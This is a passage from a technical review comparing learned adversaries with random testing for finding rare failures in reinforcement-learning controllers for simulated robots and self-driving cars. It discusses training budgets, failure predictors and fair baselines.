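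Training against a group of adversaries wasn't enough by itself. On Walker2d, RAP did no better than RARL against the fresh adversary, and its controller also walked badly without any disturbance. Concentrating on the worst three adversaries did better on all three robots, though results varied widely between runs. When Dong and colleagues updated all ten adversaries in every round instead of the worst three, the Hopper score against a fresh adversary fell from 0.84 to 0.63. That controller also couldn't withstand the worst adversary from its own training group.

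The ranking also depends on the learning algorithm. Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison with PPO, another standard reinforcement learning method. On Hopper, training against a single adversary then did as well as training against the group with the worst three (0.88 against 0.87). The group kept its lead on HalfCheetah (0.51 against 0.24) and Walker2d (0.71 against 0.51). In one case, random noise did more damage to the RAP controller on Hopper than the fresh adversary, which Dong and colleagues call the "worst adversary". This may be because the two kinds of disturbance differ, but the adversary may also have missed the strongest attack.

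Dong and colleagues prove a result about randomly drawn adversaries that uses the same arithmetic as random testing. If each adversary has a probability $s$ of coming close enough to the worst case, then $m$ independent ones all miss it with probability $(1-s)^m$. The same formula applies to independent training runs, with $s$ as the probability that a newly trained adversary beats the controller. If five such adversaries all fail, a sixth could still have up to a 45 percent chance of succeeding, at 95 percent confidence.

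Some recent tests use far more attackers. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an evaluation with 2,328 attackers for each training method and simulated robot. The attackers come from three families of learned attack, and the main result is the lowest score across the families. They falsify the controller's observations instead of pushing the robot, but each one still trains separately against the controller it attacks.

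### Recent results with pushes

*UACER* reports how five joint-training methods performed when a new adversary pushed on the frozen controller. Each score is an average over five training runs.

| Method | Cart-pole swing-up | Walker | Hopper | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 107 | 258 | 14 | 268 |
| MixedNE-LD | 0 | 233 | 15 | 227 |
| Force rising on a fixed schedule | 0 | 229 | 10 | 193 |
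| QARL | 111 | 254 | 9 | 293 |
| UACER | 335 | 342 | 97 | 313 |

MixedNE-LD adds random noise to the learning updates to help training escape poor solutions. UACER uses QARL's training scheme but estimates future reward with several networks instead of the usual two, which makes the estimates steadier.

On cart-pole, two methods scored zero in every run. RARL's average of 107 came with a spread of 183, so one or two of its controllers probably held up while the others collapsed. (The paper labels the spread a standard error, but five non-negative scores can't have a standard error larger than their mean. It is probably a standard deviation.)

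QARL had clearly beaten RARL in its creators' own tests, but here it was slightly ahead on two tasks and slightly behind on the other two. The table includes neither controllers trained without an adversary nor scores against the original partners, so it ranks the methods but doesn't show how far any of them overfitted.

*Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on humanoid robots, attributes some of the overfitting to the training partner. In a zero-sum game, the attacker doesn't necessarily keep improving, so the controller can overfit to a weak one. The paper proposes rewarding the attacker specifically for safety failures, much as Shi and colleagues did with their walking robot.

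### A second weakness behind the first

The best-known example of a repaired controller losing to a new adversary dates from 2019 and comes from a game between two simulated humanoids, a runner that has to cross a finish line and a blocker that has to stop it. The runner had trained for at least 680 million time steps by self-play, practising against earlier versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker for 20 million steps.

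The new blocker won 87 percent of episodes, compared with 48 percent for the normal one. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. When Gleave and colleagues held the runner's reading of its opponent's position at a typical starting value, the runner won 99 percent of episodes, which showed that the blocker had been winning by confusing it. Opponents that moved at random or didn't move won less than 1 percent of the time, so a tester who used only those would have thought the runner almost unbeatable.

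Gleave and colleagues next trained the runner for another 20 million steps, with half the episodes against the new blocker and half against the normal one. The new blocker's win rate fell to about 10 percent. But when they froze the runner again and trained another blocker from scratch, it won at least as often as the first had, by lying in the runner's way and tripping it.

The tripping blocker could also beat the original runner, so the second weakness had existed from the start. The first blocker never had to exploit it because confusing the runner already worked. Training the new blocker from scratch probably helped it find the weakness. Gleave and colleagues expect a new adversary to succeed even when the controller and its training partner have reached a local equilibrium, where neither can improve by small changes, because the new adversary starts from a different point.

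The repaired runner still improved in that it no longer fell for the first trick, and the next adversary had to make physical contact. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, takes this as a sign that the runner became more robust, and suggests repeating the process. Gleave and colleagues stopped after one repair, so we don't know how many rounds it would take. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar problem in games with several agents, where the protection gained from retraining collapses when attackers retrain and their number changes.

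### Keeping the old adversaries

Joint training is useful for repairing a controller because it produces failures at every stage, and the training program can save them along with the adversaries that caused them. Running the finished controller against these saved adversaries takes few episodes and no further training. It shows whether an old weakness has come back, which is a risk when training goes in cycles.

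Keeping old opponents in training also helps. When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner only against the new blocker, it no longer played well against the normal one. Training it against both largely prevented this, although the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48 to 57 percent. They propose using a growing pool of opponents in future training.

In the pushing example, even a little replay makes a large difference. If the controller minimises its average steady deviation and faces the older adversary in only 1 episode out of 100, the best coefficient has a size of about 0.82 instead of 0.95, and no permitted pushes can take $x$ beyond 0.55. A real robot would probably be harder to fix, because its weaknesses won't be limited to a single pair of opposites.

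Saved adversaries are much less useful for finding new failures. They are adapted to earlier controllers, and, as in the pushing example, an old attack may even help the new controller. Some may also have learned to limit their attacks. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* describes an adversary that attacks less strongly when the robot is already close to falling. This gave higher and steadier rewards on a simulated walker than attacking regardless of risk.

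Freezing a finished controller and training several new adversaries from different starting points is therefore a better way to find its failures. Joint training is better suited to repairing the controller afterwards, preferably with a group that includes old adversaries. The repaired controller then needs testing against another set of new adversaries, and their training counts towards the testing budget. With even the 200 episodes that Curi and colleagues allowed, random testing would have a 95 percent chance of finding any failure that occurs in at least 1.5 percent of episodes.

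## Can an adversary learn when failures almost never happen?

An untrained adversary that earns reward only when the controller fails has nothing to learn from until it sees a failure, so it waits about as long for its first one as a random tester would. For example, Uesato and colleagues used a little under 300,000 episodes to train a simulated humanoid to stand, and a typical finished controller fell about once in 110,000 episodes. An adversary that tried random starting poses for another 300,000 episodes would see about three falls, far too few to teach a neural network which poses are dangerous.

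### One failing case in a million

Suppose a controller fails from exactly one of a million possible starting conditions, and nothing hints at which one. If a tester tries them one at a time without repeats, the failing case is equally likely to come anywhere in the order, so finding it takes about 500,000 tests on average. No method can do better, because each passing test rules out one case and gives no information about the others. A tester who studies the results therefore has no advantage over one who fixes the whole order in advance.

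Random testing takes a million tests on average with repeats and about half as many without them. With a budget of 10,000 tests, the chance of finding a failure is about 1 percent either way.

A hint can greatly shorten the search. If the cases lie in a row and each test also shows which side the failing case is on, the tester can halve the range each time and finish within 20 tests. Prior knowledge helps too. Suppose the tester can pick out 1,000 cases that include the failing one nine times out of ten, and tries those first. Nine in ten searches then end within 1,000 tests, but the average is still about 50,000 because the other searches have to go through the remaining cases.

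### Learning from weaker versions of the controller

Uesato and colleagues get their prior knowledge from the controller's own training, when it was less skilled and failed more often. The training log records each episode's starting condition, whether the episode ended in failure, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the training program was adding to the controller's actions. They train a neural network on this log to predict the probability of failure. They leave out early training, when the controller failed very often, and keep the last 150,000 episodes for a driving task and the last 200,000 for the humanoid.

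Each test of the finished controller then starts from the highest-scoring of 1,000 random starting conditions for driving, or 10,000 for the humanoid. Scoring a starting condition is much faster than simulating it. If the controller passes, the next test uses a new random set.

Drawing new candidate starting conditions each time protects the tester, because the predictor can be badly wrong about any one of them. If the predictor were perfect, the fastest way to find a failure would be to identify the most dangerous starting condition and run it repeatedly.

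A simple example shows why old failures can help. Suppose the probability of failure is a product,

$$f(x, \theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta),$$

where $g$ measures how difficult the starting condition $x$ is and $h$ measures how weak version $\theta$ of the controller is. If an earlier version fails once in 1,000 episodes, then 200,000 episodes contain about 200 failures. The finished humanoid controller would produce about two. Both sets of failures carry information about the same $g$, so the predictor can learn it about 110 times faster from the weaker version. It may estimate $h$ badly for the finished controller, but this doesn't affect the search, because $h$ multiplies every candidate's score by the same number and leaves their order unchanged.

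The search could take longer than random testing if the failures don't factorise like this. Suppose earlier versions fall from 1 percent of starting poses because of a weakness that later training repairs, while another weakness affects 1 pose in 100,000 throughout. Almost all the logged failures then come from the repaired weakness. A draw of 10,000 poses contains about 100 that used to cause such failures, so the predictor nearly always picks one of those, and the finished controller passes.

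In their experiments, the method worked very well. The table gives medians over five controllers for each task.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to first failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to first failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time with predictor, including its training | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Speed-up in time | 27 times | 61 times |

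Training the predictor took most of the time, at 5 minutes for driving and 70 for the humanoid. Producing the log required no extra training, because the controller had to be trained anyway. A tester who receives a finished controller without its log can't use this method.

The size of each draw limits how fast the search can be. Even a perfect predictor can only pick a failing start if the draw contains one. At a failure rate of 1 in 110,000, a draw of 10,000 does so about 8.7 percent of the time, so the search needs at least 11.5 episodes on average. Uesato and colleagues also tried smaller and larger draws for the humanoid:

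| Candidates per draw | Median episodes to first failure | Best possible at 1 in 110,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 173 | 110 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 11.5 |
| 100,000 | 11 | 1.7 |

The predictor came fairly close to the limit with small draws but fell further short of it with large ones. It could apparently tell dangerous poses from safe ones but was worse at identifying the most dangerous ones.

A simpler use of the log is to rerun the starting conditions that caused failures in training, beginning with the most recent. On the humanoid, replay took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, compared with 110,000 for random testing. But it found nothing for one of the five humanoid controllers, however long it ran, because that controller had learned to handle every case on the list while still failing from other starting conditions. Replay also found no failures in driving. The driving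 controllers had trained on sharper bends than the test distribution contained, so fewer than 20 of the recorded failures were valid tests, and the finished controllers passed them all.

### Do weak and strong versions fail alike?

*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well failures during training predict failures of the finished controller. It ran three finished controllers in simulation on thousands of starting conditions from their training logs. One parks a car, one keeps a humanoid upright and one drives using camera images. In parking, 71 starting conditions that had failed during training now passed, and 20 that had passed now failed. The approximate rates below are calculated from the paper's counts.

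| Task | Old failures that still fail | Old passes that now fail |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 40% | 0.5% |
| Humanoid | 41% | 4% |
| Driving | 62% | 6% |

In parking, an old failure was therefore about 90 times as likely to fail again as an old pass was to start failing. In the other two tasks, it was about ten times as likely. This supports the assumption, although more than half of the old failures had disappeared in two of the three tasks. Some of the changes may be due to chance, since the humanoid and driving simulators don't always produce the same outcome from the same start. The finished controllers failed in 1.4 to 12.8 percent of these cases, so the experiment doesn't test the assumption for failures as rare as the standing humanoid's.

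A situation that once made the controller fail can be useful even if the controller now handles it. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, give the example of a car that has learned to park from a position where it once failed. Turning the car to face the other way at the start might make it fail again. Their tool, Indago, trains a predictor on the log, as Uesato's group did, but can then alter an old failure and keep the changes that raise the predicted risk of failure.

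The predictors were not very accurate. In parking, only 24 percent of the cases the predictor labelled as failures were actual failures, and it identified only 17 percent of all failures. The predictors were still accurate enough to guide a search. Across the three tasks, Indago found 50 percent more failures than picking the highest-scoring case from a random draw.

Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, tried the original method on a controller that must stop a car before it hits an obstacle. They ran each search until it found 100 failures. The table gives the average number of episodes per failure on a uniform road and on a road with a patch of different friction.

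| Search method | Uniform road | Road with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 10,738 | 22,252 |
| Predictor | 6 | 36 |
| Mixture model | 3,991 | 4 |
| Predictor and mixture model in turn | 3 | 5 |

The predictor was again hundreds of times faster than random testing, but Vardhan and Sztipanovits found that its quality varied a lot with how the controller's training had gone. They blame uneven progress, because if the controller gets worse for a while late in training, the log contains failures that reveal little about the finished version. Limiting how far each update could change the controller barely helped. Uesato and colleagues had seen the same unevenness in 50 versions of a humanoid controller from different points in training. The last version was not particularly robust.

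The mixture model fits a few bell-shaped clusters to the starting conditions of past failures and draws new tests from them. It did very well on the road with the patch but needed almost 4,000 episodes per failure on the uniform road. Vardhan and Sztipanovits suggest it does badly when the old failures lie far from the ones that remain. Alternating between the mixture model and the predictor solved this, because the mixture model could learn from the new failures the predictor found.

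### Scores that show how close a failure was

A graded score lets the adversary learn from episodes that the controller passes. In car following, one such score is time headway, the gap to the car in front divided by the follower's speed. A car that follows 30 metres behind at 20 metres per second has a headway of 1.5 seconds. If hard braking by the lead car cuts the headway to 0.5 seconds without a collision, the adversary can still learn that hard braking brings the cars closer to one.

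For written requirements, testing tools calculate the score by fixed rules. If a quantity must always stay below a limit, the score is the smallest margin at any time. If a condition only has to hold at some point, the score is the largest margin. If two conditions must both hold, the score is the smaller of their two scores. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give an example of a near miss for the 20-second speed requirement described earlier. Opening the throttle fully and then releasing it gives a top speed of 119.6 in that time and a score of about 0.4. With a pass-or-fail signal, this attempt would get the same result as leaving the car parked.

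If a score measures how close each episode came to failure, a tester can approach a rare failure in stages. The tester runs a batch of episodes, keeps the 10% that came closest to failure, searches near those, and repeats. Under ideal conditions, five stages are enough to find a failure that random testing would find once in 100,000 episodes. Uesato and colleagues considered two established methods of this general kind, the cross-entropy method and subset simulation, but judged them unsuitable because the failure signal in their own work was binary. Every passing episode had the same score, so the score could not be used to pick out the ones closest to failure.

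Their humanoid task could have had a graded score, such as how low the head dropped during the episode. Biagiola and Tonella used similar scores when they made their training tasks easier and the logs contained too few failures, with only 17 in parking and 13 in driving. They trained predictors on how close the humanoid's body came to the height limits that define a fall, how far the car strayed from the centre of the road, and how long the car took to park. Parking time is a cruder measure, since a car can park slowly without coming near a collision.

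### When the score is flat

A graded score is useful only if it changes as the tests get closer to failure. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had this problem with two of the gear-change requirements, AT51 and AT54. Gears are whole numbers, so the score tends to stay at a fixed level, such as 0.5, however close the input is to causing a violation. Their language model often found violations of speed requirements within a few attempts, but it found none for either gear requirement in ten runs of 100 simulations.

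Random sampling's competition results imply failure rates of roughly 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 4,400 for these two requirements. At those rates, a thousand random simulations would have about a 7 percent chance of violating the first and a 20 percent chance of violating the second. The language model's results do not suggest that it did better than chance.

A score can also be flat in only some directions. Another requirement in the same set is that if the engine speed stays at or below 3,000 for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay at or below 35 for the first four. To violate it, the car has to exceed 35 early on while the engine speed stays low throughout. The score is the larger of how far the engine speed goes above 3,000 and how far the car's top speed stays below 35. If the engine speed reaches 4,000 and the car reaches 25, these are 1,000 and 10, so the score is 1,000, and raising the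 car's speed to 34 doesn't change it. The tester has to bring the engine speed down almost to 3,000 before the score reflects any progress on the car's speed.

When the score is flat, the rest of the simulation may still contain useful information. FReaK fits a model of the car, which lets it learn from more than the score. It found violations of both gear requirements in every run, using fewer than ten simulations on average.

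In DreamTest, Xu and colleagues apply this idea to learned controllers. Earlier predictors learn from only one label per logged episode, usually pass or fail. DreamTest instead trains a network on every step to predict what the controller will observe next, what it will do, and whether the episode will end in failure. Even a long, successful episode therefore provides many examples of how the controller behaves. Given a new starting condition, DreamTest uses the network to generate several whole episodes without running the simulator, then averages their predicted outcomes.

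Xu and colleagues tested whether generating episodes helps by comparing the full method with a version that used the same trained network to judge the starting condition directly. On their measure, a random ranking would have a score about equal to the failure rate.

| Task | Failure rate in log | Without generated episodes | With generated episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.026 | 0.121 | 0.156 |
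| Humanoid | 0.070 | 0.205 | 0.210 |
| Driving | 0.115 | 0.177 | 0.393 |

The benefit was largest in driving, where the outcome depends on how the car handles each bend. It was negligible for the humanoid, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the robot falls.

Each method then proposed 50 cases to run in the simulator. The best versions of DreamTest found an average of 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 in driving, compared with 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8 for the best earlier predictors. The humanoid difference could be due to chance. Random testing found fewer than one failure in parking and driving and at most four for the humanoid. Its driving result is surprising because the finished controller failed on 12.8 percent of the roads from the log, so 50 similar roads should have produced about six failures. The roads in the random tests were probably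 easier.

### Exploring when the reward points the wrong way

Some rewards lead an adversary away from failures. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure, so its adversary receives a small penalty for each unlikely disturbance and a very large one if the episode ends without a failure. Until the first failure, every episode receives the large penalty, so their total rewards differ only in the small penalties. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that the adversary may then learn to choose only ordinary disturbances, which a good controller can handle.

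The usual solution is still to add a hand-made hint to the adversary's reward, such as a smaller final penalty when a pedestrian ends up closer to the car. For example, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, test a ship's collision-avoidance system with an adversary that steers several other ships. Its reward guides them towards chances to intercept the ship being tested and discourages abrupt changes of course.

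Koren and Kochenderfer wanted to avoid such hints, which can be hard to design. They used Go-Explore, an algorithm that had set records on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which a player must complete long sequences of actions before earning any points. Go-Explore keeps a pool of partial action sequences. It picks one, replays it, and tries random actions from the point where it ends. It is more likely to pick sequences it has rarely used, so the search keeps spreading even when it earns no useful reward.

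The experiment used a simulated car that approaches a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. At each step, the adversary sets the pedestrian's acceleration and adds errors to the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The experiment compared Go-Explore with deep reinforcement learning and with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences and extends the promising branches.

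| Scenario | Steps | Distance hint | Deep reinforcement learning | Tree search | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | yes | failure found | failure found | failure found |
| Medium | 50 | no | none | failure found | failure found |
| Hard | 100 | no | none | none | failure found |

Of the three methods, deep reinforcement learning found the most likely failure in the easy scenario, but it found no failures once the hint was gone. The missing hint may not be the only reason, because in the easy scenario the pedestrian also started two metres closer and average disturbances were enough to cause a collision. The experiment had no random tester. Tree search and Go-Explore both tried actions drawn uniformly from the permitted range, so plain random sequences might have found some of the same failures.

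### Working back from a known failure

One known failure can make similar ones much easier to find. Suppose a failure requires ten correct choices in a row, each from four options. A random sequence succeeds about once in a million attempts. But if the tester has a failing sequence and can start the simulator just before the last choice, a new adversary needs about four attempts to get that choice right. It can then learn the other nine the same way, starting one choice earlier each time, for a total of about 40 attempts.

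The backward algorithm starts training an adversary near the end of a failing episode and moves the starting point back as the adversary learns. Because the adversary can depart from the original sequence, it may find a better one. When Koren and Kochenderfer applied the algorithm to the failures from all three search methods, it found more likely failures in every case.

The tester still needs a first failure to work back from. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, find one in a less accurate simulator that needs less computation, then adapt that failure to the detailed simulator. They used the pedestrian crossing again and tried four ways of simplifying the simulator. The table counts simulation steps rather than episodes because many of the backward algorithm's episodes are short.

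| Simplification | Detailed steps, direct search | Detailed steps, working back | Cheap steps beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 44,800 | 19,760 | 25,600 |
| Rounded numbers | 46,800 | 13,320 | 57,200 |
| No filtering of noisy measurements | 44,800 | 18,600 | 112,000 |
| Simpler model of the car's sensors | 135,000 | 6,330 | 100,000 |

Only the last case saved steps overall, so the method helps mainly when the first simulator is much faster than the second. This was the case with DriveSim, a detailed driving simulator from NVIDIA, used as the second simulator. The backward algorithm found a failure there in 4,060 steps, which took ten hours, after 265,450 steps in the faster simulator. At DriveSim's speed, a direct search of 44,800 steps would take more than four days.

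Starting with the network trained in the less detailed simulator further reduced the number of steps needed in the detailed one, to 2,840 with rounded numbers and 2,750 without filtering. But in other attempts, the trained network found no failure where an untrained network did. Koren and colleagues suspect that the trained network's choices sometimes varied too little for it to explore.

Some failures exist only because the simpler simulator is inaccurate. The algorithm drops a candidate failure if it moves the starting point back five times in a row without finding a failure in the detailed simulator. Other failures may occur only in the detailed simulator. These are harder to detect, and Koren and colleagues warn that starting from the simpler simulator's failures could make them harder to find.

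## Does the advantage hold with equal budgets and equal powers?

Many experiments give the adversary more than they give the random tester. It may get thousands of extra episodes for training, change its pushes more often, or benefit from a more sensitive failure check. A fair comparison should:

- count every episode the adversary uses, including those spent on training, on choosing settings and on training runs that came to nothing
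- give both methods the same starting conditions and disturbances, with the same limits on how large the disturbances are and how quickly they change
- detect failures in the same way
- include random testers that hold a push, switch its direction or draw only extreme values, as well as one that redraws at every step
- repeat everything from several random seeds, including the adversary's training.

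The adversary may still observe the system and react to it, because the comparison is testing that ability. Repeating the training matters because a single trained adversary is only one sample of the method, however often it is run. If half of all training runs produce a useless adversary, a tester needs two runs on average to get one that works.

### The same collision detector for both

In 2023, Haq, Shin and Briand published MORLOT, which uses reinforcement learning to test a self-driving system in the CARLA simulator. At each step, MORLOT makes a small change to the car in front, a pedestrian or the weather to try to make the system violate any of six requirements, such as staying in its lane. It clearly beat random changes in the original experiment. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*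 (2024) and found that the two methods had detected collisions differently.

The simulator has collision sensors and reports the distance between objects. When a sensor registers a collision, the reported distance is often still slightly above zero. MORLOT used the sensors, but random testing by default used only the distances, so it missed most of the collisions it caused. The table gives the average number of violations per four-hour run, over 20 runs.

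| Route | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, distances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

As in the MDPFuzz replication, the original lead disappeared once both methods ran under the same conditions.

MORLOT had hardly learned anything. It kept a table with a row for every exact combination of 19 measurements, and because most of these vary continuously, it almost never saw the same combination twice. Giamattei and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network and gave the adversary the single aim of making the system hit the car in front. The four hours included training time. This adversary caused about twice as many collisions as random changes on the straight and right-turn routes, but fewer on the left-turn route.

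The result on the right-turn route is the most relevant to whether a method finds any failure at all. In the replication, random testing had caused only nine collisions with the car in front over 20 runs on that route, so at least 11 runs had none.

Random testing did well on the left-turn route by luck. Only 4 of the 17 changes affect how the car in front drives, and random choices often undo one another, for example by steering left and then right. The car in front therefore drove almost straight ahead, hit an obstacle at the start of the bend and stopped partly in the lane, where the car being tested ran into it. The learned adversary was rewarded for reducing the distance between the two cars, and it did so by steering, which seldom caused a collision on this route.

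These runs had the same time limit, the same powers and 20 repetitions, so they come close to a fair test of a trained adversary. But the random tester redrew its action at every step. A random tester that held each steering change for a few seconds might have done better on the two routes where random testing lost.

### Episodes or hours

A budget can limit episodes or computing time, and the choice can change which method finds more failures. Kang and colleagues gave five fuzzers and random testing 12 hours each. On the two-legged walker, 5.6 percent of the tests proposed by one fuzzer, QDFuzz, ended in a crash, compared with 1.8 percent of random tests. But random testing ran about 445,000 tests in that time and QDFuzz only 132,000, so random testing found more crashes (8,026 versus 7,330).

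In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) model this trade-off by assuming that a random test takes 1 unit of time and a guided test takes $c$ units. On the walker, $c$ was about 3.4 for QDFuzz, but its tests were only about 3.1 times as likely as random tests to cause a crash.

In CARLA, simulation takes most of the time, so both methods ran a little over 2,000 tests. QDFuzz found more crashes on average (195 against 157), although its results varied widely between runs. Comparing methods by number of episodes is therefore reasonable when the simulator is slow, but it favors elaborate methods when the simulator is fast.

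Guided search can also outperform random search more consistently. *Mosaic* (2023) compared four methods of searching for violations in systems with AI controllers, with 30 trials per method on each of 16 problems. Random search never did better than the other three.

### The break-even point

On average, an adversary that takes $C$ episodes to train finds its first failure sooner than random testing if $C + 1/q < 1/p$, where $q$ is the chance of a failure per episode with the trained adversary and $p$ is the chance with random testing.

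With $C = 2{,}500$ and $q = 0.3$, the left side is about 2,503, so the adversary beats random testing only if fewer than 1 in 2,503 random episodes fail. Training uses almost all of the adversary's episodes, so even a perfect adversary with $q = 1$ would save only about two.

The adversary does better if the tester wants many failures, because it is trained only once. For $k$ failures, the condition becomes $C + k/q < k/p$.

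| Failures wanted | Adversary's average cost in episodes | Adversary wins if random testing fails less often than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,503 | 1 in 2,503 |
| 10 | 2,533 | 1 in 253 |
| 100 | 2,833 | 1 in 28 |
| 1,000 | 5,833 | 1 in 6 |

A trained adversary can be slow to find its first failure but then find many more quickly, although those failures may be nearly identical.

The adversary also has an advantage that a comparison of averages doesn't show. After 2,500 training episodes, it has a 97 percent chance of causing a failure within ten more. Random testing has the same chance over 2,510 episodes only if at least 1 in 704 episodes fails. If the failure rate is between 1 in 704 and 1 in 2,503, random testing is faster on average, but the adversary is more likely to have found a failure by episode 2,510. With a budget of 2,400 episodes, the adversary would still be in training.

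Another way to spread out the training effort is to use the same adversary on several controllers. *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* (2019) describes a game in which the controller under test must escape a pursuer. A random pursuer succeeded about 10 percent of the time, while a trained one caught its target from 68 percent of starting positions. On a single controller, the trained pursuer would find its first failure sooner than the random one only if it learned in eight episodes or fewer. If training took 2,500 episodes, a tester would have to use the pursuer on about 290 similar controllers to make up for them. Such reuse is at least possible, because the trained pursuer also caught targets whose step size differed from the one it had trained against.

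If failures occur during training, the tester should simply compare $1/p$ with the number of episodes up to the first one.

### Two car-following controllers

The 2020 study by Kuutti and colleagues is a good case for this arithmetic. It tested two neural networks that each drive a car and try to stay two seconds behind the car in front. One had learned by imitating examples of driving and the other by reinforcement learning. Both had passed a ten-hour randomised test in which people defined the lead car's manoeuvres, including emergency ones, and the simulator varied details such as top speed and timing.

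Kuutti and colleagues then let an adversary drive the lead car in five-minute episodes. They trained five adversaries for each controller in each of four speed ranges, with 2,500 episodes per adversary. The 100,000 episodes, over 8,000 hours of driving, produced 11,243 collisions. The reinforcement-learned controller caused only 16 of them. The table shows averages per training run.

| Lead car's speed (m/s) | Imitation: collisions | Imitation: first collision | Reinforcement: collisions | Reinforcement: first collision |
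|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–30 (as in training) | 486.6 | episode 563 (47 hours) | 0 | none |
| 12–30 | 799.6 | episode 245 (20 hours) | 0 | none |
| 12–35 | 644.0 | episode 579 (48 hours) | 2.0 | episode 922 (77 hours) |
| 17–35 | 315.2 | episode 1,031 (86 hours) | 1.2 | episode 2,451 (204 hours) |

(Two of the first-collision figures probably leave out runs that found no collision. The paper gives them as 245.3 and 922.3, and five whole numbers can't have an average that ends in .3. Leaving out unsuccessful runs makes the adversary look faster than it was.)

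The randomised test found no collisions, but it stopped after ten hours. Within the speeds the imitation-learned controller had trained on, the adversary needed an average of 47 hours to cause its first collision. It would usually have found none either if it had stopped after ten hours, so these results don't show that it finds failures random driving would miss.

The ten-hour test of random driving was as long as 120 episodes and had no collisions. If random driving caused a collision once in 563 episodes, it would be as fast as the adversary, but a ten-hour test would still have an 81 percent chance of having none. By the $3/N$ rule, the result shows only that fewer than about 1 in 40 episodes of random driving end in a collision. The adversary reaches a first collision sooner if the random rate is below 1 in 563, but nobody measured whether it was.

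Kuutti and colleagues could have measured the random collision rate by running 12,500 random episodes in the same speed range, as many as their five adversaries used there. This would have added only an eighth to their simulation time. If none of those episodes had ended in a collision, the random collision rate would almost certainly have been below 1 in 4,000, and the adversary would clearly have outperformed random testing.

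In the controller's own speed range, the study's adversary caused a collision in 19.5 percent of episodes, including episodes from before the adversary had learned anything. At that rate, it would have been practically impossible for the randomised test to run for ten hours without a collision. The conditions weren't identical, since the randomised test let the lead car drive at between 17 and 40 metres per second, but the difference in speed range is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

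The adversary also reversed the apparent safety ranking of the two controllers. In the randomised test, Kuutti and colleagues recorded a smallest gap of 1.74 seconds, or 24 metres, for the imitation-learned controller and 1.11 seconds, or under 8 metres, for the reinforcement-learned one. But the imitation-learned controller, which looked safer on these figures, caused 11,227 of the 11,243 collisions in the adversarial test.

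This comparison doesn't depend on the missing random baseline, because both controllers faced the same kind of adversary for the same number of episodes. The exact ratio is less informative, because each training run tends to settle on one kind of collision and repeat it, so the number of collisions depends heavily on how early the adversary finds one it can cause.

According to Kuutti and colleagues, the collisions happen because the imitation-learned controller keeps accelerating whenever the gap is longer than two seconds, even if the car in front is already braking. The adversary exploited this by braking hard while the car behind was speeding up. A tester that switched between full acceleration and full braking at random times might well do the same by accident, so it would have been a useful baseline.

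### A four-legged robot with the same force limit

*Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) notes that few researchers have worked on generating failures for legged robots. The comparison by Shi and colleagues is still one of the best available. Four kinds of random push never toppled their robot in 1,000 trials, while a learned adversary with the same limit of 100 newtons along each axis toppled it every time.

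The adversary and the random tests had the same limit on force, but the adversary could change its push more often. It could do so every time the controller chose an action, while the random tests that varied their push did so only every two seconds.

For the contest with human volunteers, Shi and colleagues trained another adversary that could change its output only five times a second and couldn't read the robot's joints. Like the volunteers, it could also alter the robot's sideways and turning commands. It made the robot fall after 1.38 seconds on average, compared with 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds for the three volunteers who succeeded. So the adversary didn't need to react faster than a person can move a joystick.

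In 1.38 seconds, that adversary makes about seven choices. Suppose each choice sets both forces and both commands to their maximum or minimum, and only one exact sequence causes a fall. There are $16^7$ such sequences, so a random tester would find the right one about once in 270 million attempts. In practice many sequences probably work, and a long episode offers many moments at which to start one, so the true figure could be far lower. Measuring it would require a random tester that makes choices at the same rate.

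The budgets were also unequal, because the comparison left out the main adversary's 240 training iterations, and one iteration normally includes many episodes. Random pushes caused no failures in 1,000 trials, but their true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 333 episodes. If training took more episodes than that, random pushes might have caused a first fall sooner.

The stronger controller that Shi and colleagues attacked had competed in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition held underground. They gave its adversary up to three powers, all with tight limits:

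- changing the movement commands by up to 0.5 metres per second, or 0.5 radians per second for turning
- falsifying the robot's sense of its own orientation by up to 3 degrees
- pushing its feet with up to 15 newtons.

None of these powers alone made the robot fall, but every combination of two or three did. A fair random baseline for this controller would therefore have to vary several things at once. Standard push tests vary only the force, so no number of them would have found these failures.

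### Humanoids under random and learned disturbances

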